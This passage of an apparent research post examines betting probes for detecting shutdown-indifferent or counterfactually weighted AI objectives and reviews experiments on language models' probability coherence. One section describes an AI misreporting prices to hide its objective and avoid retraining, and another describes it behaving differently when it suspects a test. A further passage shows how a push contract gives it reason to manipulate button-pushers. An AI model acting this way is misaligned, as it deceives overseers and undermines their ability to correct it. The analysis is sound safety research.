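For example, take an ordinary AI whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth. It will have £10 if nobody presses the button and £2 if somebody does. An extra penny is then worth five times as much to it after a press. If a press has a probability of 0.2, the AI's price for a very small press contract, per £1 of payout, is

(0.2 × 1/2) / (0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/10)

or about 56 pence. That is close to the weighted AI's 50, although this AI has no unusual objective. It would still pay almost £1 for the bet with a refund unless somebody pushes, which is a good reason to include that bet in the probe.

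Weights distort the answer even when utility is linear. Tsakas supposes that the woman with the paralysed husband gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovering, and values money 81 times as much if he does. The quadratic scoring rule is meant to make 10 per cent her best answer. But the extra value she puts on its payments if he recovers turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 9 to 1, so her best answer is 90 per cent.

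No other payment rule would do better. Under any rule, each possible answer brings a set payment in each outcome. The weighted AI ranks these sets of payments exactly as an unmodified AI with the implied belief r would, so the two give the same answer under every rule. A rule that gets the truth from one of them must therefore get a false report from the other. The experimenter needs some other kind of evidence to tell them apart.

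### Showing the AI a record

One option is to show the AI a record of the button going down each time someone pushed it. Suppose the mistaken AI is 99 per cent sure that the button goes down half the time whether or not anyone pushes it, and gives a 1 per cent chance to the truth, that it goes down exactly when someone pushes it. Its price for the bet with a refund is then 50.5 pence. The button is twice as likely to go down after a push if it works, so each time this happens, the AI's odds that the button works double. Its price rises to 62 pence after five such pushes and 96 pence after ten.

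The dogmatic AI gives the truth a probability of zero, which is still zero after any number of doublings, so its price stays at 50 pence. The weighted AI's price doesn't move either, because its world model already predicts that presses follow pushes and its weights don't depend on evidence.

The record has to show how the button behaves in general. A clue about one press won't work, just as the witness to a coin toss couldn't distinguish an AI that valued money more after heads from one that expected heads. A long series of fair tosses does distinguish them, because the AI with the wrong belief will lower its price for heads to 50 pence, while the other will keep paying 75.

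This remedy can fail if the mistaken AI distrusts the record or thinks it comes from a different button. Letting the AI watch the pushes itself is safer. Even then, we can't use the record to tell the dogmatic AI from the weighted one.

### Comparing prices with forecasts

The dogmatic AI believes what its bets imply. If asked how often the button goes down after a push, it will answer half the time, whereas the weighted AI's world model predicts almost every time. The experimenter can therefore tell the two apart by comparing each AI's betting prices with its forecasts.

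The easiest way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask for one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well such answers measure what a model believes. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, some requesting a probability and others a decision, and tried to explain all 16 answers by a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models, and the probabilities those models stated were relatively good measurements of the hidden number.

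Comparing prices with forecasts for many events helps, because different weights produce different patterns. An AI that values money three times as much when an event happens will bet at three times its forecast odds. It will pay 43 pence for a contract on an event it forecasts at 20 per cent, 75 pence at 50 per cent and 92 pence at 80 per cent. With counterfactual weighting, the price of a press stays the same whatever the AI forecasts. The mistaken AI and the dogmatic AI both bet at prices that match their forecasts, so this test can't tell them apart.

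If the experimenter can't trust the AI's stated forecasts, called-off bets can sometimes replace them. In Tsakas's example, a leading expert who knows everything the woman knows about her husband puts his chance of recovery at 10 per cent, so her own report of 90 per cent looks like wishful thinking. But suppose that in the drug trial from the previous section, she prices the bet on the placebo at 12.5 pence if it stands only when he recovers, and at 75 pence if it stands only when he doesn't. Those prices imply that she, like the expert, gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovering without the drug.

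The method doesn't need a drug trial. She could bet on whether a doctor who predicted his recovery was an expert or a charlatan, if she knew the chance of each. An experimenter could use a prediction about the button in the same way. This wouldn't work with the weighted AI, because it bets as if a press were unrelated to anything that came before it.

### Selling information

The experimenter can also offer to sell the AI facts and see which ones it won't pay for. Suppose the AI may buy a press contract for 50 pence, and can first pay to find out whether somebody has pressed the button. An ordinary maximiser wouldn't buy the contract without knowing, because the probability of a press is only 0.2. If it could find out first, it would buy only after a press, making 50 pence one time in five, so the information is worth 10 pence to it. The weighted AI won't pay anything for the information,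 because it values the contract at 50 pence whether or not the button has been pressed.

Willingness to pay for a test of the wiring separates the mistaken AI from the other two. Suppose each AI is offered a contract for £600 that pays £1,000 if there is a press, with a refund if nobody pushes. The mistaken AI values the contract at £505, so it would turn it down. But it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a test would show that the button works. If the test did show this, the AI would buy the contract for a one-in-five chance of gaining £400, worth £80 on average. It will therefore pay up to 80 pence for the test. The dogmatic AI and the weighted AI won't pay anything, because neither has any doubt about how the button works.

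| | Mistaken AI | Dogmatic AI | Weighted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for the bet with a refund, after ten pushes and ten presses | 96 pence | 50 pence | 50 pence |
| Forecast of a press after a push, before seeing the record | about 50% | 50% | almost 100% |
| Most it will pay for a test of the wiring | 80 pence | nothing | nothing |

The facts an AI ignores can also show what kind of indifference it has. The 2015 indifferent agent would pay for a weather forecast that helped with its construction work, but not for an inspection of the emergency stop, which matters only if someone presses it. A refusal alone isn't enough evidence of indifference, because an AI also has no reason to buy a fact it already knows.

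Buying information is a choice, so it depends on r like any other bet. Therefore only the forecasts distinguish the dogmatic AI from the weighted one. Economists have another method, which Tsakas traces to Jacques Drèze in 1961. They let the agent influence the event. An AI could, for example, pay to make a coin land heads. This method is of little use for a shutdown button, because the designers of an indifferent AI chose its objective so that it would have no reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

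### What can theory recover from behaviour?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an outsider can work out how a capable agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. The outsider instructs the agent to pursue goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. For example, a maintenance robot told to either repair a machine or find an engineer is in effect choosing between two bets with the same prize, and its choice indicates which it is more likely to manage.

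Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem is that its choices determine P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.2, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 6 percentage points. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, the method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, and the average error fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. A second theorem shows that nothing can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate results.

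The main theorem assumes a finite world with unchanging rules, in which the agent can observe everything and get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything. A permanent shutdown would break the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, since it could never get back from being shut down.

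The more serious limitation of a betting probe is that the experimenter has to know the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues infer an agent's world model from its behaviour and its goal. They compare this with planning, which derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, but an experimenter testing an AI with an unknown objective has only its behaviour.

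They also show that their method recovers an agent's world model if the agent is competent by the standards of that model, rather than in reality. The weighted AI acts as if r were its world model, so the method should return something like r. Behaviour may not even show that an agent's beliefs obey the rules of probability. Christensen cites Lyle Zynda's argument that any preferences that fit consistent beliefs also fit a set of inconsistent ones, if we combine those with utilities in an unusual way.

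Training the AI to report its forecasts honestly may not work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one that the AI's own model makes most likely. In the paper's setup, an evaluator rewards the AI for answers that seem correct, so the AI may learn to give whatever answer the evaluator would give. For example, an AI might learn to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. When it later sees a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, it could report the bug or say what the engineer would have said, because either habit would have earned full reward in training.

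The first theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. In that case, every AI that makes the best choices for its reward however its environment changes will copy the evaluator instead of being honest. The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Training may then produce an AI that copies the evaluator, if the training method doesn't favour one fully capable AI over another.

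The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but doesn't show that honest AIs are rare. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI instead of relying on its behaviour. Both theorems assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The first also assumes that the AI's answers affect nothing except its reward, so it doesn't cover an AI that could use its answers to influence a press.

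Forecasts about a shutdown button are relatively easy to check, because the experimenter can push the button and see whether it goes down. It is much harder to check whether anyone would notice if the AI cut the wire. Friedl and colleagues point out that scoring rules pay an agent with fixed goals to be truthful on one occasion, while honesty training has to produce an AI that tells the truth without being paid. A betting probe does pay the AI, so their theorems don't apply to its prices, but those prices reveal only r.

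### When the AI knows what its prices reveal

An AI may also misstate its prices on purpose. If the designers plan to retrain any AI that prices the button strangely, a weighted AI that wants to keep its present objective has a reason to hide that objective. It can do this easily by naming the prices an ordinary maximiser would name, which its world model already contains.

An AI can also misreport its beliefs at little cost. Suppose the experimenter uses the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which the AI names its highest price and then trades at a random one. For the £1 bet with a refund, the weighted AI's honest answer is 50 pence. If it says £1 instead, it expects to lose 12.5 pence when the bet stands, which happens one time in five, so it expects the lie to cost 2.5 pence overall. If avoiding retraining were worth £1 million to the AI, the contract would have to pay more than £40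 million to make honesty the better choice.

The AI may also suspect that the bets are only a test and that nobody will pay out. If it thinks this has a probability of 0.9, the expected cost of the lie falls to a quarter of a penny. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants. They examined whether the models could tell such tests from real use and whether they tended to do so unprompted. The unprompted tendency varied between models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), also from the institute, reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If that continues, an experimenter may find it harder to notice when an AI is treating the bets as a test.

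An AI that suspects it is being tested can give different prices even if it is honest. The weighted AI's objective applies special weights to its own shutdown button. If the AI thinks the test button is fake, it has no reason to apply those weights and will price a press of that button like any other event. The probe would then show nothing unusual, even though the AI would still misprice a press of its real button.

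The experimenter can partly avoid both problems by looking for bets in the AI's ordinary work. An AI that skips an easy precaution against a press, or accepts a worthless warranty on the shutdown wire, reveals something about r without anyone offering it a contract. But these choices are harder to interpret than prices because the AI may have other reasons for making them.

### When the bet gives the AI a stake in the button

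A bet can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Suppose an ordinary maximiser that cares only about money could raise the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0.9 by annoying the programmers, at a cost of 10 pence. A contract that pays £1 on a press is then worth up to 80 pence to it, because it can buy the contract and then annoy them. If it could also rule out a press for 5 pence, it would sell the same contract for as little as 5 pence and then prevent the press. Neither price is close to the 20 pence implied by its original forecast.

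A gap between an AI's buying and selling prices is a warning that the probe may give the wrong answer. An AI that dislikes risk will pay less for a contract than it would accept to sell it, like the bettor with £1 in the first section. An AI that will pay more than it would accept probably expects to influence the result.

The weighted AI has no reason to influence the press, even if it holds a press contract, because it scores its actions with the button already set. But the probe also includes a contract that pays out if somebody pushes the button, and the weighted AI prices pushes correctly. If it holds a £1 push contract, persuading somebody to push the button raises its expected winnings by 80 pence. The probe therefore gives the AI a reason to manipulate people, which its designers had tried to remove. Raising the stakes to discourage the AI from lying about prices also gives it more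 to gain from this manipulation.

Misreading the prices can also lead to bad incentives later. In *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, Grant and Karni (2002) analysed an employer who designs a contract around the beliefs that a worker's choices imply. If those aren't the worker's real beliefs, the contract may encourage the worker to act against the employer's interests. Similarly, someone who wrongly read the 75 pence price for heads as a forecast would see no need to guard the coin before paying the AI a £10 fee, and the AI would spend £3 of it to make the coin land heads.

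Putting the person who pushes the button behind a locked door removes much of the AI's incentive to interfere. It also helps if that person pushes the button or leaves it alone before the AI names its prices, and the AI learns the result only afterwards. The AI can't then change whether the button was pushed, though it may still have a reason to tamper with the record used to decide who gets paid.

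## What have betting tests of language models found?

A betting probe is easiest to interpret when the agent prices ordinary events consistently and in line with its forecasts. Several research teams have checked whether language models do this, without paying the models. Some treat a stated probability as a price and calculate what a trader could win by betting against it, while others describe a bet and ask the model whether to accept it.

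### From broken rules to trading profits

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) checked models' answers against equations that any consistent set of probabilities satisfies. The answers often broke these equations, in ways that resemble people's mistakes. When the researchers asked about the same event repeatedly, the models' answers varied most for events with middling probability estimates, as people's answers do.

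Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recounts how Daniel Paleka and colleagues soon measured such errors by how much an adversary could be sure of improving on a model's forecasts. They checked forecasts of related events, such as an event and its negation, against each other and found large inconsistencies even in models that reasoned at length. The more consistent models were also more accurate. Nikhil Chandak and colleagues later trained a model to forecast real events, and it did better on Paleka's checks even though the training hadn't targeted consistency.

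### How much could a trader be sure of winning?

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on the stock market. They chose 100 combinations of a stock and a date, showed each model the stock's last 60 daily returns, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. They combined four basic ranges into 14 events and asked about each in a separate conversation. They then found the set of bets that guaranteed a trader the most profit for each £1 staked.

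In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and "a small fall or a small rise" 0.8167, although the first two add up to 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a contract on each of the two separate events from the model, sell it a third of a contract on the combined event, and make 1.1 pence whatever the stock does.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 pence per £1 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 19.9 pence for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less. The average squared error of the forecasts was between 0.197 and 0.216 for every model, though the more consistent models again tended to be more accurate.

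GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when questions covered two things at once. Adding events that involved two stocks together raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.24 pence per £1, and adding events that linked several days also raised it. These results are the closest to a contract on "push and press", which also combines two events.

The wording of the question mattered more. Profit rose when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. It rose most when the user expressed optimism about the stock, or guessed a probability of 70 per cent while admitting they knew little about forecasting. Some irrelevant remarks increased the profit about tenfold. Telling the model to follow a set forecasting procedure also made its answers less consistent. Asking about all 14 events in one message almost eliminated the profit.

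Random variation explains little of this, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats 95 per cent of the time. Andrews and Sarkar caution that they studied only stock returns and tried the different wordings on only one model.

### The same question in two conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about politics, technology and other news. They looked for three kinds of mistake: probabilities that should add up to 1 but don't, a broader event with a lower probability than a narrower one, and different probabilities for two descriptions of the same event. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every model made each kind of mistake in more than half of the cases. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made mistakes in 10 per cent of cases and Gemma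 4 31B in one case out of 30.

Models can also give inconsistent probabilities for the same claim when only the format changes. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested four small models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and derived betting prices from each model's probability of answering "yes" or "true". Within one question format, a trader's median guaranteed profit was at most 2.4 pence per £1. But a trader betting on the same claim in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, made between 2 and 15 pence on average. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but less so about mountain heights and river lengths, which it had learned less well.

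Dragonevskiy's explanation is that a language model learns to predict text by many writers who disagree with each other. Suppose half of them assert a claim and half deny it. In one style, 80 per cent of the text comes from people who assert the claim, and in another, 80 per cent comes from people who deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will price the claim at 80 pence in the first style and 20 pence in the second. Both prices are reasonable if the style shows who is writing. But a user's choice of style isn't evidence about whether the claim is true, so a trader can buy in the second style and sell in the first. Training on more text of the same kind wouldn't remove the gap.

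An experimenter running a betting probe has to decide whether to offer the contracts in one conversation or in separate ones. In a single conversation, the model can use arithmetic to make its prices agree. Separate conversations show more of how it would bet in ordinary use, but they produce inconsistencies unrelated to its objective. It seems best to do both and compare the results.

Even the method used to read a model's answers can create a false result. In one of Dragonevskiy's early runs, a Russian letter used as an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's apparent answers. Comparing prices across formats revealed the error.

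### Do conditional probabilities fit together?

A probe that uses called-off bets also requires the model's conditional probabilities to be coherent. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this on 767 medical records in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They showed each of seven models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be if the patient did or didn't have diabetes. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the model's first answer to give the probability the model should have reached.

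The probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, differed from the correct ones by about 24 percentage points, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by about 50. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information by then.

In a simpler check, Yamin and colleagues withheld one fact about a patient and asked language models for the probability of an illness. They then asked for the probability of each value the missing fact could take, and for the probability of the illness given each value. The first answer should equal the average of the illness probabilities given each value, weighted by how probable the model said each value was. The language models' answers typically departed from this equality by much more than those of a statistical model fitted to the real data, and no language model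 was consistently the best.

Reasoning seems to help a lot. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and told the models exactly how likely each experimental result was for each kind. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed one but made up the results. Once it could run code, it matched the ideal agent.

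Pal and colleagues had asked for only a one-letter answer, which may partly explain their much worse results. But the protein task also supplied every probability the models needed. Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing the models' own probabilities with a game of twenty questions. In this game, a model's guesses about an animal should follow from how likely it thinks each answer is for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. None of these experiments offered a called-off bet, so how well models would price one is still unknown.

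### Do models bet on what they say?

In their second experiment, Pal and colleagues asked the same seven models about 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. They took each model's probability either from a number it stated or from the chance that it would answer "true". They then gave the model an imaginary $100 and the market's probability, and asked it to bet to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

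Each model bet on the side its own forecast favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, however the researchers measured the forecast. The GPT models often bet against their own forecasts more than half the time. When asked to maximise the logarithm of their money, most models placed bets that were further from the best bet implied by their forecasts than betting nothing would have been.

The stronger models could do the arithmetic. When told that a coin was fair and that the market price implied a 25 per cent chance of heads, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount. The models also mostly chose the same side under both betting goals, so their choices weren't just random.

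The set-up may explain part of the gap. The models saw the market's probability when they bet but not when they made their forecasts. A model that moved its forecast from 0.7 to 0.6 after seeing a market probability of 0.5 would have a good reason to bet less, but not to change sides. The betting prompt also included an instruction to form a fresh estimate first, so the models may have bet on that estimate rather than on their earlier forecasts. Pal and colleagues accept that some of the inconsistencies may come from measuring the models' confidence poorly.

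Yamin and colleagues compared models' forecasts with their medical decisions instead of with bets. They gave 200 cases for each of four medical problems to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and ran GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning. The models had to state the probability of an illness and also diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects all of the model's information about the patient's condition, someone who knows that probability shouldn't be able to predict the true diagnosis any better by also seeing the decision.

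Knowing the decision improved the prediction for all 16 combinations of model and medical problem, but it reduced the squared error by only about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. In nine of the combinations, the models' decisions clearly moved in the expected direction as the stated probability rose. Only Llama 4 Scout, on children with fever, clearly broke this rule.

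These tests allow the model to have almost any utility function. An AI that forecasts honestly but values money three times as much when a coin lands heads could pass both, because its forecasts still guide its choices. The tests show whether stated probabilities matter to a model's decisions, but not whether it bets at the odds it states. Yamin and colleagues also say the tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting.

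Smolin and Wilder did vary the odds. Some of their 16 questions per case described a bet that gained 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event happened and lost one point otherwise. At four points to one, a model should accept if it gives the event a probability of at least 20 per cent. In other questions, they posed the same choice without a bet, either telling the model to act if the probability was at least 20 per cent or saying that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm.

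Researchers tested nine models. For the most capable models, one hidden number per case predicted answers the researchers had held back, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The model's stated probability alone provided over 90 per cent of that predictive power. Weaker models did much worse, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another form. Their bets alone would therefore suggest that they thought the events less likely than they said. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

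Smolin and Wilder warn that their results cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. They also found that a model's forecast can change as it reasons. When two models each wrote several lines of reasoning about the same case and then gave several forecasts from each, differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Pal and colleagues tested mostly older models and counted a failure whenever a bet fell on the wrong side of the market's price. A small change in a forecast that was already close to that price can cause such a failure. Smolin and Wilder's main measure is whether a model is more willing to act in cases it thinks more likely, so a model that always demands slightly too generous odds can still score well. Stated probabilities therefore seem to predict which bets a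 capable model will prefer, but they predict the exact price at which it will switch less reliably.

Andrews proposes inferring a model's beliefs and values together from how it divides a budget. Suppose the model has £10 to spend on contracts for heads and tails. It buys more heads than tails when both cost 50 pence, but more tails than heads when heads costs 40 pence and tails costs 60. For an agent that doesn't enjoy risk for its own sake, the first choice makes sense only if heads is at least as likely as tails, and the second only if heads is less likely, so no single belief fits both choices.

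The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition that an agent's choices meet exactly when some belief and some such utility function explain them all. Andrews reports no experiments and says nobody appears to have run this test on a language model. An AI whose objective has fixed weights could pass it, and the belief that explained its choices would then be r. Andrews adds that passing the test shows only that a model has some consistent belief and goal, either of which could be terrible.

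### Do newer models do better?

More capable models generally match their bets to their forecasts better. Smolin and Wilder found this in all three of their settings. Of the models they examined for framing effects, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to following the odds it was given. But Pal and colleagues found that accurate models were only moderately better at betting on their own forecasts. When they measured confidence by the chance of answering "true", the models whose confidence best matched how often they were right tended to place worse bets, judged by the models' own forecasts.

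The evidence on consistency is less clear. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had the lowest guaranteed profit of the 15 models Andrews and Sarkar tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. So a newer or more capable model is not always more consistent, at least about stock returns.

Some apparent progress may just be overconfidence, because a model that prices every claim at almost £1 or almost nothing can easily avoid contradicting itself. Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter model was nearly certain about most claims, often without good reason. This fits Andrews and Sarkar's point that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome still gives a trader no guaranteed profit.

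Training can reduce inconsistency. Dragonevskiy penalised a small model for the profit a trader could make from it, and also rewarded it for accurate prices. The average profit from betting across formats fell to 4.1 pence per £1, compared with 11.6 pence for copies trained only to answer questions correctly. Accuracy did not fall. Without the reward for accurate prices, two of four training runs went wrong. Some models learned to price every claim at 50 pence, which is consistent but useless, while others gave extreme prices that had little to do with whether the claims were true.

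### How small a distortion could a probe find?

The guaranteed profit in Andrews and Sarkar's test also equals the smallest error that could explain the inconsistency, if we allow every price to be wrong by up to that amount. In their example, raising the two lower prices by 1.1 pence and cutting the highest by 1.1 pence makes all three consistent. The average error needed is 0.2 pence for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 pence for Mistral Small 3.2.

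A probe can't reliably detect a distortion smaller than the agent's ordinary errors. Suppose designers make an agent value money more if a fair coin lands heads, then ask it to price a bet that pays £1 on heads. If its prices are usually wrong by 0.2 pence, a 1 per cent increase in the value of money would be just large enough to notice. If they are usually wrong by 20 pence, the agent could price the bet at up to 70 pence, which would mean valuing money more than twice as much after heads, and the price would still look like an ordinary mistake.

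We can do the same calculation for the independence test. In the earlier example, an ordinary maximiser prices a press, a push and "push and press" at 20 pence each, while an AI with equal counterfactual weights prices them at 50, 20 and 10. The test measures the excess, which is the price of "push and press" minus the product of the other two prices. The table shows how close the two agents' excesses can get if each price is wrong by up to a given amount.

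| Largest error in any price | Lowest excess for the ordinary maximiser | Highest excess for the AI with counterfactual weighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 pence | 0 |
| 2 pence | 13.2 pence | 3.4 pence |
| 5 pence | 8.8 pence | 8.3 pence |
| 6 pence | 7.2 pence | 9.8 pence |

The test can always tell the two agents apart if no price is wrong by more than about 5 pence. GPT-OSS-120B would probably meet this standard even after an irrelevant remark that made it ten times less consistent, but Mistral Small 3.2 probably wouldn't. Dragonevskiy's profits from betting across formats ranged from 2 to 15 pence, so some were below the limit and some above it. The called-off bet tolerates larger errors. The two agents price it at £1 and 50 pence, so the test could still tell them apart with an error of just under 25 pence.

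Repeating the offers averages out random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't remove consistent errors, such as requiring better odds whenever a question mentions betting. The experimenter has to measure those errors with control contracts and different wordings.

These limits may also be too optimistic. As in the example of rain and late trains, an agent can have consistent prices and still wrongly treat related events as independent, so a low guaranteed profit is not evidence that a model handles correlations well. None of these experiments measured how often ordinary models price related events as if they were independent. The experimenter would have to measure this with the control contracts on a light switch and a lamp.

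### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a betting test of a model trained to be indifferent to shutdown or trained with counterfactually weighted rewards. The closest examples are the agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference about how long they run, but the neutrality and usefulness scores Thorstad describes don't involve bets.

Offering bets to Cullen's language models would be an easy way to start, but Thornley's theory doesn't predict a specific price for a contract on early shutdown. A model trained with counterfactual weights would give a clearer test, because the theory predicts all of that model's prices.

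The smallest useful experiment would train copies of one small open-weight model to run an imaginary workshop. Each prompt would describe a button that goes down if and only if somebody pushes it, and give the probability that somebody will. The model would choose how to prepare. For example, buying materials might earn points if the button stays up, while packing away the machines might earn points if it goes down. Some payoffs would also depend on whether anybody pushed the button.

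Half the copies would earn points based on what happened in the simulation. For the other half, a program would ignore the push, toss a coin to decide whether the button was down, and award points based on the toss. Every copy would see the same correct descriptions of the button in its prompts. None would see a bet during training, because their later bets might then only repeat prices they had been taught directly.

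After training, the experimenter would offer each copy four contracts: one on a press, one on a push, one on both together, and one that pays on a press but is called off if nobody pushes. The same four contracts on a light switch and a lamp would serve as a control. In separate conversations, the experimenter would ask for unpaid forecasts of all these events.

| Bets on the button | Bets on the lamp | Forecasts for the button | Likely explanation |
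|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the push | Correct | Correct | The training changed the objective, and the bets reveal it |
| Independent of the push | Correct | Independent of the push | The training changed what the model believes about the button |
| Independent of the push | Independent of the switch | Either | The training made the model worse at correlations in general |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | What the model learned in the workshop doesn't affect its bets |

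Training a language model to act as if the button were independent of the push could well teach it that the button really is independent, because the model has no separate parts for its objective and its world model.

Training may also make the model's answers less stable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions several times and found that the leading ones rarely contradicted themselves, but models trained on narrow tasks to display a particular behaviour usually contradicted themselves a lot. This is why the copies with ordinary rewards matter. They get the same amount of narrow training, so if their prices are also erratic, the experimenter can't blame the counterfactual weights.

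Five training runs with each kind of reward would give ten models. In the earlier example with moderate noise, each contract needed 45 offers. At that rate, testing all ten models on eight contracts each would take 3,600 offers, about 1 per cent of the 365,100 answers that Andrews and Sarkar collected.

The experimenter shouldn't know which models received which rewards. If someone else labelled the ten models at random, the experimenter could try to sort them into two groups of five using only their prices for the button and the lamp. Guessing would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all ten right.
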